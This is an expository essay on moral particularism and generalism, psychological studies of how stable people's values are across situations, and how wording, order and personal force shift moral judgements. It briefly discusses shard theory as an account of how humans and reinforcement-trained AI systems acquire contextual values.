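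Cullity objects that these aren't the reasons people act on. I go to the pub because I would enjoy it, even if it is also prudent. This may show that Crisp has misidentified the person's reason, but it leaves open whether prudence or honesty always counts in an act's favour.

Dancy denies even that. He holds that almost all the standard thick concepts vary, so an act may be no better for being considerate. McKeever and Ridge describe a compromise proposed by Rebecca Stangl, who thinks of each virtue as aiming at a target and of vices as tendencies to miss. A judge's mercy can make a sentence worse if it leads the judge to miss what justice requires, so mercy does not always count in an act's favour. Cruelty always involves missing some target, so it always counts against an act. Constantine Sandis holds that the instruction to be kind has no exceptions, but that it doesn't follow that we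 should act kindly on every occasion, so the value of the character trait stays constant while the right act varies.

All these views move much of the sensitivity to context into deciding when a word applies. Before we can apply a principle against dishonesty, we have to decide whether a particular lie is dishonest, and that may depend on almost anything. Such principles could also become empty. If "murder" just means wrongful killing, everyone can agree that murder is always wrong, and the same would be true of cruelty if the word meant causing pain wrongly. So a principle against cruelty is informative only if we can recognise cruelty without first deciding that the act is wrong. Often we can, since it is easier to see that Tyler is being cruel to the cat than to say in general when causing pain is wrong.

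### Explaining the exceptions

A principle can also include a hedge, as in "breaking promises is wrong, other things being equal". If the hedge only means "except when it isn't", the principle is useless. Väyrynen describes how to give the hedge content by asking why a feature such as promise-breaking matters when it does.

One of his examples is inequality. Perhaps inequality is bad when, and because, it is unfair or fails to benefit everyone. This account explains both why inequality is usually bad and when it isn't. Suppose that two people each have 10 units of well-being and a policy raises them to 12 and 15. Both people gain, so on this account the resulting inequality may not count against the policy. If the policy instead left them with 8 and 17, the inequality would normally count against it, though perhaps not if the poorer person had knowingly gambled and lost.

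The fuller reason failed to do this. Suppose promises matter because they let people bind themselves by their own choice. Then Sam's threat stops the promise from counting, and so does the lie about the flight, which nobody had listed. Your wish to sleep late doesn't stop it from counting, because that wish has nothing to do with how you came to make the promise. The promise's force changes from case to case, but the point of promising stays the same, and we can use it to predict those changes.

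Mark Lance and Margaret Little interpret hedges differently. They read "lying is wrong" as a claim about normal conditions, similar to "tigers have stripes", which one stripeless tiger doesn't refute. In a game where deception is part of the fun, conditions aren't normal and the usual objection to lying doesn't apply. This reading allows for exceptions nobody has thought of, but it requires some way to tell which conditions are normal.

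A particularist can in turn ask whether unfairness always counts against a policy. If it doesn't, its exceptions need explaining too, and nothing guarantees that the explanations will end. Väyrynen also acknowledges a dispute about whether principles explain anything at all. If each right act is right because it produces the most happiness, then the principle of utility is true in every context, but it may only summarise these individual explanations without explaining anything itself.

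Cullity himself thinks that enjoyment can count for an act in some contexts and against it in others, but that making others suffer for your own enjoyment always counts against an act and is always wrong. Even if saving the world required hurting a megalomaniac, you should hurt him to save the world and not for fun. We can easily construct constant considerations like this one by taking a case in which a variable reason counts against an act and including the agent's motive in the description.

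Cullity also explains why some reasons vary. Enjoyment, promises and laws all have contents, and the contents can be bad. Cullity calls such considerations *presumptive reasons*. Like Dancy's default reasons, they count unless something undermines them. Cullity adds that a presumptive reason is undermined when its content goes against another norm that a good person would recognise. Malicious enjoyment, for example, goes against the norm of helping people. The norm against lying rests on respect for other people's aims, so Cullity thinks there is no reason at all not to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is.

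This comes close to one rule for when reasons change, but the rule can take several steps to apply. Suppose you enjoy forcing a thief to hand back a purse. Force normally counts against an act, so your enjoyment looks suspect. But the thief's aim is bad, which undermines the objection to force and may therefore remove the objection to your enjoyment. Cullity doesn't present his list of norms as complete, so we can't say how many steps there might be.

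### What is left of a reason?

The arguments so far defend generalism. Berker argues that particularists have a problem of their own if they hold both that any reason can count for an act in one context and against it in another, and that no finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict.

He compares reasons to forces. In Newton's physics, the gravitational pull of one body on another depends only on their masses and the distance between them, and the total force on a body is the sum of the individual pulls. If the pull between two bodies could vanish or reverse when a third body moved, and no formula gave the total, it would be hard to say what "the pull of this body on that one" meant.

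Berker tries several definitions of a reason. On one, a reason is a fact that would settle the matter if it were the only relevant one. Such a fact would be a reason in every context, which holists deny. On another, a reason is a fact whose removal would make the act less right. This conflicts with Dancy's view that friendship can be a reason to do something for a friend even if doing it for someone else would be better still. In that case, removing the friendship would make the act more right.

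A third option is to say that a reason counts towards an act's being right, which makes sense only for some ways of combining reasons. Let r₁ and r₂ be the weights of two reasons, positive if they favour the act and negative if they oppose it. The table shows how the total changes under four of Berker's formulas when r₁ goes from 0 to −3.

| Formula for the total | Change if r₂ = 5 | Change if r₂ = −5 |
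|---|---|---|
| r₁ + r₂ | −3 | −3 |
| r₁³ + r₂ | −27 | −27 |
| r₁² + r₂ | +9 | +9 |
| r₁ × r₂ | −15 | +15 |

With the first two formulas, a reason against the act always lowers the total. With the third it raises the total, and with the fourth its effect depends on the other reason, so it would be strange to say that r₁ "counts against" the act in either of the last two rows. Particularists therefore need the true way of combining reasons to resemble the first two, and Berker asks how they could know this about a function they say nobody can write down. He thinks the same problem arises if a reason counts in favour of the act itself, rather than its rightness.

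This last step is less secure than the rest. We can often know the direction of something's influence without having a formula for the result. A particularist might also say that "counting against" just means lowering the total. Berker replies that if we can learn that much about the function from the phrase's meaning, we might learn more, perhaps enough to write the function down. This is possible, but he gives no argument for it.

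Particularists could avoid the problem by accepting a finite rule for combining reasons, such as Tucker's, in which context sets the weight of each reason and we then add the weights. Berker doubts that many particularists would want this, because they would have to join debates they consider misguided, such as whether the right act needs the most support or only enough. Particularists could instead stop talking about individual reasons and say that the whole situation determines the verdict. But they would then have to give up their main argument, which was that reasons vary.

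### A rule of unknown length

Both sides still accept a constant rule, but they disagree about its length. A classical utilitarian thinks the rule fits in a sentence. McKeever and Ridge think it is longer but finite, and Holton thinks no finite statement of it would be complete.

A rule can be endless without being arbitrary. Holton compares ethics with arithmetic, for which Kurt Gödel showed that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths and no falsehoods. People still learn arithmetic and prove things in it. People can also follow a rule that they cannot state. Some particularists compare moral judgement to perception, and McKeever and Ridge reply that a fluent speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing which rule it breaks. Similarly, someone who simply sees that an act is wrong may or may not be following a principle.

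No collection of moral judgements could settle the question. Any finite set of judgements fits some finite rule, since the rule could simply list them, and any rule that fits them all might fail on the next case. We can more easily find out how well a short rule works for the cases people actually meet. Väyrynen remarks that "killing is wrong except in self-defence" can be a reliable guide in our world even if it doesn't capture what is fundamentally wrong with killing. The shorter rule "killing is wrong" also works well in most places. In a world like that of the *Mad Max* films, where most killings might be in self-defence, it would usually give the wrong answer, although the moral principles there would be the same as ours.

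## How stable people's values are across situations

Psychologists study whether what people care about stays the same from one situation to the next, and the answer depends partly on what they mean by a value. This question is separate from philosophers' disagreement about how moral considerations work, which doesn't concern what people actually care about.

In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2003) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport, and with friends or strangers, whereas an attitude usually concerns something more specific. Most psychologists who study values use Schwartz's theory, and *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) repeats his definition almost unchanged.

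Schwartz wanted to separate people's values from their reactions to current events. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart had asked people to choose among goals for their country, and classed them as "materialists" if they put economic and physical security first. When other researchers replaced one of the goals, fighting rising prices, with creating more jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially. More people count as materialists on the jobs version when unemployment is high, and on the prices version when inflation is high. Schwartz adds that choosing to protect free speech can be a poor sign of tolerance, because an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government may also choose it.

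This definition doesn't require a value to have the same influence everywhere. Schwartz says a value's contribution to an action depends on its importance to the person and its relevance to the action. He gives no formula, but suppose we multiply the two. Someone gives honesty an importance of 6 and kindness 4. If honesty has a relevance of 0.2 to a choice and kindness 0.9, kindness contributes more, 3.6 to 1.2. If the relevances are swapped, honesty contributes more, 5.4 to 0.8. Each value's importance is the same in both cases, much like Tucker's default weights. Evidence against Schwartz would have to show that importance itself changes, for instance that what people care about most at home doesn't help predict what they care about most at work.

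Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two AI alignment researchers who proposed *shard theory* in 2022, use "value" to mean "a contextual influence on decision-making". They were dissatisfied with arguments that assume an AI will have a single fixed goal, so they based their theory on how they think brains learn. On their account, the brain's built-in reward system strengthens whatever thoughts led to a reward, making similar thoughts more likely in similar contexts. A baby who likes juice first learns to grab a juice pouch in front of her, then to go and find one, and later to work out where one might be. A *shard* is a collection of learned influences like these. Turner and Pope expect AI systems trained by reinforcement to acquire values in a similar way.

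Evidence can't refute shard theory's definition of a value, but the theory also predicts that a value will be strongest in situations like those where the person learned it. It would count against the theory if people's values were just as strong in unfamiliar settings, or if people with the same abilities, built-in rewards and experiences had very different values. One value with a steady influence would not be enough, because Turner and Pope could say that it is a shard that responds to an unusually wide range of contexts.

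### Cheating at school

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave roughly 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, pupils marked their own exam papers, unaware that the researchers had already copied their answers. Other tests took place at home, at parties and in athletic contests. *Time* magazine reported that in an early set of tests at a Manhattan school, 3% of the 245 pupils cheated when teachers watched closely, and more cheated when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention.

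That difference could arise even if the children had very consistent characters, since being alone might make everyone a little more likely to cheat. Whether the same children cheated in different tests is a better measure of consistency, and to a small extent they did. The average correlation between two tests was about 0.23, where 1 would mean that one test perfectly predicted the other and 0 that it was no help. Results on one test therefore accounted for only about 5% of the variation in results on another. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a set of specific habits that children learn in particular situations, which is close to what shard theory later proposed.

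However, a low correlation between single tests is compatible with a real general tendency. If k tests have an average correlation of r with each other, the average score on those tests should correlate with the average on another k similar tests by

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With a correlation of r = 0.23 between tests, the reliability of a child's average score rises from 0.23 for one test to 0.73 for nine. Influences specific to one test, such as how much a child likes sport, tend to cancel out in the average, while any general tendency to be honest remains. We can therefore learn a good deal about how honest a child is elsewhere from nine tests, but little from catching the child cheating once.

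Even nine tests would measure only conduct. A child may think cheating is wrong and still cheat to avoid a bad mark. Hartshorne and May recognised this difference and developed separate tests of moral knowledge, which they describe in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*.

### Averages and profiles

Walter Mischel revived the dispute in 1968 by arguing that people's behaviour is much less consistent across situations than psychologists had assumed. Many of his critics replied that psychologists should look at people's average behaviour.

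Diener and Larsen (1984) collected 3,512 reports from 42 people at random moments in their daily lives. Single responses were rarely very consistent from one situation to another, but people's average levels tended to be consistent across situations and stable over time. Fleeson (2001) had people describe their behaviour several times a day for two or three weeks. A typical participant ranged from quite reserved to quite outgoing, and covered nearly the whole range on other traits as well. Yet differences between people's averages were almost perfectly stable, so someone who was more outgoing than most in one half of the records was very likely to be so in the other half.

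Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright (1994) found that some of a person's variation between situations, which an average treats as noise, follows a recurring pattern. Over six weeks, they observed 84 children for an average of 167 hours each at a summer camp for children with emotional and behavioural problems. They recorded how each child behaved in five kinds of situation, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. In Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, a textbook figure based on the study, both children have about the same overall level of verbal aggression, but different situations provoke it. Macmillan's *Personality in context* plots two such children at two different times to show that each child's pattern recurs.

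Mischel and Shoda called these patterns *if–then profiles*: if this situation arises, then the child does that. They proposed that people notice different features of a situation, and that those features set off different thoughts and feelings. A boy who sees every approach by another child as a threat may lash out at friendly children and behave well with strict adults.

An invented example shows how someone can be inconsistent across situations but stable over time. Suppose Ana and Ben each have ten chances a month to tell someone an unwelcome truth in each of three situations. The table shows how often they tell it.

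| | To a friend | To a boss | To a stranger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, May | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Ana, June | 8 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Ben, May | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben, June | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Ana and Ben have the same average, and each person's number in each situation changes by at most one between May and June. But Ana is far franker with friends than with bosses, and Ben is the opposite. A researcher who looked only at averages would miss this difference, and one who compared only friends and bosses might think that neither person had a settled character. Someone who knew their numbers for each situation in May could predict their June numbers quite well.

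The profiles don't show why Ana and Ben behave this way. Ana may value honesty everywhere but be afraid of losing her job. Ben may tell his boss the truth because mistakes at his hospital can kill people, and spare his friends' feelings about their haircuts because little is at stake. Or he may enjoy embarrassing his boss. A profile can also be stable without being admirable, as when a man is always polite to wealthy customers and rude to waiters.

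### The same value at home and at school

Frankness and aggression are behaviours, whereas Schwartz's claim is about how important values are to people. The most direct test is to ask the same people how important a value is to them in different parts of their lives. *Value Differentiation in Adolescence* (Daniel, Schiefer and colleagues, 2012) reports such a test with 3,497 adolescents in Israel and Germany. They rated statements such as "as a student, it is important to me to be creative" on a six-point scale, then rated matching statements about themselves as family members and as Israelis or Germans. The statements covered achievement, conformity, self-direction (independent thought and action) and benevolence, which in Schwartz's theory means care for people close to oneself.

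Benevolence was most important to the adolescents as family members and least important as students, and the reverse was true of achievement. This pattern held in all four cultural groups studied. Ratings varied modestly more between contexts among older adolescents than younger ones, and among immigrants than non-immigrants. The adolescents were rating what was important to *them*, though some may have given the answers they thought a good student should give. In other samples, people who rated only one context gave similar answers, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from comparing contexts.

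The average importance of a value can therefore change between contexts, but the people who care most about it in one context may still care most about it in another. Psychologists call this stable ordering *rank-order consistency*. In *One and Not the Same*, Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012) measured it among 2,008 non-immigrant adolescents. The correlations between ratings of the same value in two contexts ranged from 0.21 to 0.60, with an average of 0.42 in Israel and 0.52 in Germany. A student who valued politeness more than others did at home would probably, but not certainly, do so at school too.

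The shortfall from 1 may not all be due to context. Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo compared these figures with how well ratings in one context matched ratings in the *same* context later. An earlier study had found correlations of 0.66 to 0.88 after two weeks. They conclude that context matters, but their own pilot with 48 adolescents gives little support for this, because the correlation after 24 days was 0.49, no higher than the correlations across contexts. Each score also came from only three questions, with an average reliability of 0.65. The usual correction for unreliability, dividing by 0.65, would raise the average correlations across contexts to about 0.65 and 0.80. This rough calculation suggests that rank-order consistency is higher than it first appears. The shifts in average importance are stronger evidence that context affects values.

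The same researchers then studied 2,016 adolescents from minority groups, who also rated their values as members of those groups. In Israel, these ratings correlated positively with the ratings in other contexts. In Germany, among immigrants from Turkey and the former Soviet Union, the correlations for conformity and self-direction were negative, from −0.23 to −0.41. The adolescents who valued conformity most as members of their ethnic group tended to value it less than their peers did when rating their values as students, family members or residents of Germany.

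This is the clearest evidence in these studies that the ranking of people by their values changes across contexts. The researchers suggest that the adolescents saw conforming to their ethnic culture as independence from the society around them. If so, the inconsistency may arise partly because the same description covers different behavior. Being obedient as a Turk and being obedient as a pupil in a German school can mean obeying different people, who may want opposite things. A girl who keeps to her grandmother's customs despite her classmates' teasing scores high on conformity in one context and low in the other, but she might describe herself as loyal in both.

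Studies of values at work have also had trouble applying Schwartz's general theory. *Establishing circularity*, which presents a questionnaire on work values, reports that several questionnaires from outside Germany don't reproduce the relations between values that the theory predicts, but that studies asking people to rank or rate work values have had some success.

Much of the evidence on separate contexts comes from adolescents, whose values are still developing. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes earlier research in which values were least stable in childhood and could change within months. Long-term studies of adults measure change over time rather than across situations, but they give some idea of how stable the general ratings are. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* followed 10,860 people over 11 years. For each of seven values, differences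 between people accounted for 45% to 59% of the variation in ratings. The rest was variation within the same person over time, though part of that must be measurement error.

Lake and colleagues, in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, measured the values of 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. People's most important values were much more stable than those they cared less about, while personality traits were about equally stable whether people had them strongly or weakly. Lake and colleagues suggest that an important motive affects behaviour across many situations, while circumstances can easily thwart a weak one. This is plausible, but they did not measure behaviour or compare situations.

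### Values from one hour to the next

Schwartz and his colleagues have studied values over much shorter periods. In *Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States* (2018), Ewa Skimina, Schwartz and colleagues distinguish *value traits*, which guide a person over time and across situations, from *value states*, which guide a single act. In a related study, *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior* (2019), a phone app prompted people seven times a day for a week to report what they had just been doing, whether they had chosen to do it, and how important various goals had been to them at that moment.

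The 2018 study covered 13,873 acts by 374 people. Schwartz's theory places values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite, so personal success is opposite care for others. Value states followed this pattern when people had chosen what to do, but not when another person or the circumstances had imposed the activity. What someone aims at during a compulsory meeting may therefore be weak evidence of their values. An engineer who infers an AI system's values from its behaviour faces a similar problem if instructions determined most of that behaviour.

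The distinction between value states and value traits also makes the two definitions of "value" look less opposed. A state changes from hour to hour, as a shard's influence does, while a trait is supposed to persist. Schwartz can accept that achievement matters more to someone during an exam than at dinner, and Turner and Pope can accept that some influences affect nearly every decision. They differ more in where they start. Schwartz starts with a general goal and explains its varying influence by how relevant it is to the situation, while Turner and Pope start with influences learned in particular contexts and have to explain how any of them become general.

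### Why people care more about those they can see

Turner and Pope use this starting point to explain why people often care more about someone they can see. Suppose your friend Bill has usually been in front of you when you helped him. Helping him brought some reward, such as his thanks or your own relief, which made the thoughts that led you to help more likely to recur in similar contexts. Seeing Bill struggle with a heavy box therefore activates those thoughts strongly, while an email mentioning his bad back may activate them only weakly.

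The same account could explain why nearly everyone would wade into a pond to save a drowning child, as in Peter Singer's example, but few give money to save a distant one. But there are other possible explanations. Evolution may have given people a stronger response to visible distress whatever they later learn, and someone at the edge of a pond can also be surer that their help will work and that nobody else will provide it. The gap was well known before shard theory, so explaining it is only modest evidence for the theory. A better test would be to study people who have done most of their helping at a distance, such as telephone helpline volunteers. If Turner and Pope are right, being able to see someone in need should make less difference to whether these people help.

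Critics object that this describes habits and biases rather than what a person values on reflection. You probably don't think Bill's pain matters less when he leaves the room, and if you forgot to answer his email, you would call it a lapse. People also choose goals explicitly and direct their attention towards them, as when a student makes herself listen to a dull lecture. Some critics think this kind of reflection gradually combines people's impulses into more general aims, such as making everyone they love happy, which apply well outside the contexts where the impulses arose.

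Shard theorists can reply that people learn to reflect, and that their existing values influence how they do it. Turner gives the example of an otherwise kind man who becomes abusive towards his wife whenever they stay at a particular holiday home. If he knows this about himself, his kindness can lead him to avoid going there when he is somewhere else, even though it doesn't control what he does in the house.

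Under Turner and Pope's definition, the influence that takes over in the house is as much a value as the man's kindness. That is a strange use of the word, since he regards the abuse as something to prevent, and the influence behind it would not be one of his guiding principles under Schwartz's definition. But the broad definition is more useful for predicting what he will do. His wife needs to know how he behaves in that house, whatever he sincerely says about his principles elsewhere, and users of an AI system have a similar need.

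What a person endorses on reflection helps show whether their values call for a change in their behaviour between contexts. Even after reflection, they might still treat someone they can see differently from someone they can't. A doctor may treat the patient in front of her before she answers a message from another, and still think afterwards that she was right, because she could see how ill the first one was. But if she had left the message unanswered all week only because its sender was out of sight, she would probably apologise.

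## What shifts people's moral judgements

People can't always tell by reflection what has influenced their moral judgements, so psychologists give different groups the same case with one detail changed and compare their answers. If the answers differ, we still have to ask whether the detail should have mattered. Hardly anyone thinks an act becomes worse because a questionnaire asks about it second, but most people think it matters whether the person you lied to was a friend. It is harder to say whether it matters that you killed someone with your own hands.

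### The same facts in different words

Many of these experiments use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless somebody pulls a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996) found that more people agreed with pulling the lever when the question described this as saving the five than when it described it as killing the one, although everyone knew that five would live and one would die. But wording sometimes had only a small effect in the paper's experiments, and sometimes none.

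Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found a much larger effect in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% preferred the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, while the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group preferred the certain option.

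Training in philosophy doesn't seem to reduce the effect of wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave similar problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the others. Philosophers who claimed expertise on this effect showed it just as strongly.

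McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments on how wording affects moral judgements, with 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the two groups' average ratings differed by a mean of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who read the more favourable wording would give a higher rating than a random person who read the other wording 64% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference.

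The true effect is probably smaller. The published literature contained fewer small experiments with weak results than expected, and many results were right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues estimated what the missing experiments would have shown, the average effect fell to 0.22, or 56% on the same measure.

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment on how five kinds of framing affect moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, Carl can save five swimmers by making a noise that diverts a shark towards a fisherman. Some participants read that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in" the five being saved, and others that he should make the noise, which will result in the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly affected only the laypeople, though Wiegmann acknowledged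 that this result would not survive a correction for testing several effects. In a version of the disease problem, framing affected both groups. Across all five cases, the effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Sometimes changing the wording of a question changes its meaning. *Wording effects in moral judgments* reports that people given 15 short cases were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Someone can consistently think that a frightened witness was wrong to lie and that nobody should blame her for it.

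### Which case comes first

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also varied the order of three cases based on the trolley problem. In *Switch*, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people to one. In *Push*, someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. *Drop* is like *Push*, except that a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. Each participant rated *Switch* and one of the other two from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 meaning neither good nor bad.

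| | Average if rated first | Average if rated second | Effect of order (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

People rated diverting the boxcar as mildly good, but as very slightly bad when they had just considered a different way of killing one person to save five. The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other academics. Half the participants were told to consider other versions of the case and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but order affected them just as much. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases were no less affected.

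Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, describe a pattern in earlier results that fits the large change in Switch. They argue that order affects judgements of an act only when people normally accept it and have just rejected the act proposed in another case. In their own experiment, with 25 people in each order, 32% said that the agent shouldn't turn the trolley in Switch when the most acceptable case came first, and 68% said so when the least acceptable case did. For the case like Push, the shares were 76% and 80%. The smaller changes in Push and Drop in the later, much larger experiment suggest that the pattern is a strong tendency rather than a strict rule.

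Mihailov (2023) describes the effect on Switch as an acceptable act becoming unacceptable without any change in its relevant features. This is true of the act, but the person judging it may have learned something. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may notice for the first time that pulling the lever also kills a man who was in no danger. People who rate Switch first can't revise their answer after reading Push, so a difference between the two groups' ratings doesn't prove that they would still disagree once both had read both cases. Learning is a less plausible explanation for philosophers, most of whom already knew the trolley problem.

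A better test is to ask a general question after people have seen both cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, asked about the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. 62% of philosophers endorsed it when they had seen cases like Switch first, and 46% when they had seen cases like Push first. In the 2015 experiment, however, the figures were 59% and 62%, so order made no clear difference. The evidence that order changes verdicts on cases is much stronger than the evidence that it changes people's principles.

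### Killing with your own hands

Philosophers have often explained the difference between Push and Switch with the doctrine of double effect, since the hiker's body stops the boxcar while the person on the side track is merely in the way. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tested another difference, which they call *personal force*. An agent uses personal force when the force on the victim comes from the agent's muscles, as when someone pushes a man by hand or with a pole. Opening a trapdoor doesn't count, because gravity makes the victim fall.

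Each participant received one of four versions of the footbridge case, with between 72 and 160 people per version. Joe pushed a workman off the bridge with his hands, pushed him off with a pole, dropped him through a trapdoor with a nearby switch, or dropped him through it with a switch some distance away. People rated the act about equally acceptable whether Joe used his hands or the pole, and whether the switch was near or far. They rated pushing with the pole as less acceptable than using the nearby switch (d = 0.40).

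Another 91 people judged a case in which a speedboat could rescue five people only by losing a passenger who couldn't swim. On a scale where 1 meant forbidden and 4 meant permissible, the average rating was 2.28 for pushing the passenger out by hand, 2.33 for pushing with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that the passenger fell out. The difference between the oar and acceleration ratings was larger than in the footbridge case (d = 0.69).

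In all these cases the harm was a means to saving people. Greene and colleagues gave each of 366 people one of four new cases to see whether force also mattered when the harm was a side effect. In one, Joe runs across a narrow bridge to reach a switch and collides with a man, who falls to his death. In another, Joe deliberately pushes the man out of the way. People judged the deliberate push less acceptable than the collision or the two cases that involved no personal force.

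Greene and colleagues then reanalysed ratings of 19 dilemmas from an earlier experiment. Higher numbers mean that people found the act more permissible.

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| No personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |
| Personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |

Force lowered the average by 0.66 when the harm was a means. When the harm was a side effect, the average was 0.28 higher with force than without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So force here, like the modifiers discussed earlier, strengthens the objection to harming someone as a means but has no clear influence of its own.

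Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether harming one person to help several is better, worse or the same if the harm is personal and face to face. About 60% said it was the same, and only 10% to 14% said it was worse. Yet participants gave an average badness rating of 5.3 to Push, in which the agent shoves the victim by hand, and 4.5 to Drop, in which the agent opens a trapdoor. The two cases differ mainly in this respect, so most participants apparently responded to a factor that they didn't think made an act worse.

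A possible explanation is that people treat physical force as a sign of intent to harm. Outside thought experiments, someone who shoves a person towards a train is nearly always trying to hurt them. Greene and colleagues suggest that part of the mind monitors plans for bodily action and rejects plans to harm someone with the agent's own muscles. Such a check would work well in daily life but still give the wrong answer about Joe and the trapdoor.

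The researchers also think their results are awkward for philosophers who accept the doctrine of double effect because it seems intuitively right, since that intuition depends partly on muscular force, an unlikely basis for a moral principle. In the experiment with 366 people, whether harm was a means or a side effect made no detectable difference unless force was also present. But the reanalysis did find a difference without force, with averages of 3.58 and 4.25. So intention may matter to people even without force, though less than it does with force. Intention also has much more support than force as a moral principle. Over half of the philosophers in the 2015 experiment agreed with the doctrine that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

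Some of the differences between these cases may also reflect doubts about the facts. People who expected Joe's plan to turn out worse than described tended to find it less acceptable. If you doubt that one man's body can stop a trolley, you have a good reason not to push him. Greene and colleagues adjusted for these expectations and still found that force affected people's judgements.

Another disputed factor is whether the case is about you. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) describes an experiment in which people judged whether someone was obliged to shoot one captive to save the others. Among people without philosophical training, 19% said yes if the agent was "you" and 53% if it was a man called Jim. Among philosophers, 36% said yes for "you" and 9% for Jim. Demaree-Cotton replies that the change of agent may be relevant, because you know more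 about your own motives and abilities than about Jim's. The dispute may not need settling, since Horvath and Wiegmann found no similar effect in either group in a large sample.

### Friends, strangers and family

Relationships are easier to defend as a reason for judging acts differently. A restaurant can bill a customer for dinner, but a father who billed his ten-year-old son would be behaving badly. Tage Rai and Alan Fiske proposed a general account of such cases in 2011, in which moral judgement serves to regulate relationships and people apply four main standards. *Unity* calls for looking after members of a group as one's own, *hierarchy* for obedience from subordinates and protection from superiors, *equality* for even shares and taking turns, and *proportionality* for rewards that match each person's contribution. On this account, the father's bill is wrong because it applies proportionality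 to a relationship that calls for unity.

Brian Earp, Molly Crockett and colleagues tested a related idea in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* (2021). They asked 423 Americans how far various relationships, such as those between siblings, housemates or romantic partners, should involve care, reciprocity, hierarchy and mating. They used the answers to predict how wrong another 1,320 Americans would judge particular acts to be in particular relationships. These predictions were very accurate, and better than predictions based on how closely related two people were, how close they felt or how much they depended on each other.

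This is good evidence that people's judgements vary with relationships in an orderly way. It fits a constant rule, roughly that it is wrong to fail someone in the ways your relationship calls for, even though the same act is wrong in one relationship and harmless in another. But the expectations may themselves be unjust. In a society where most people thought wives should obey their husbands, the same method would presumably predict that they would condemn a disobedient wife, and it might predict this very accurately. (Philosophers also disagree about how much people may favour those close to them.)

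The same moral judgement can depend on a relevant difference, such as whether a lie is told to a friend, and on an irrelevant one, such as the order in which cases are presented. Demaree-Cotton describes an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron (1996) in which Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda. He knows that a third of the cars made that year break down at 50,000 miles, and his has done 40,000. When Kathy asks which year had the defect, he tells her it was 1983, and she buys the car. Participants rated Nick's behaviour in three versions of the story, with Kathy as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger version came first, 88% thought it worse to deceive the friend, compared with 66% when the friend version came first.

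### How often would a judgement change?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has used results like these to argue against *moral intuitionism*, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. He argues that people need independent support for a moral belief if they form it in circumstances where such beliefs are unreliable, and ought to know this. Beliefs that change with framing are unreliable, he says, because the facts stay the same and at least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong. Many moral beliefs change with framing, and people ought to know it. He concludes that they need to support those beliefs by inference.

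Demaree-Cotton replies that the argument depends on how often framing changes a belief. In the Mazda experiment, answers differed by 22 percentage points between the two orders. Demaree-Cotton infers that a random participant had a 78% chance of giving the same answer in the other order. Across a range of experiments on order and wording, that chance averaged about 80%. The average chance of a changed answer was therefore about 20%, well below the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had offered as a clear case of too much.

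McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object to this calculation because a difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their minds. In the Mazda experiment, 12% of one group and 34% of the other denied that deceiving a friend was worse. If the 12% would have denied it in either order, only 22% would change. But if the order moves some people in the opposite direction, the 12% and the 34% could be entirely different people, and as many as 46% would change. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people under both orders, which few experiments on framing do.

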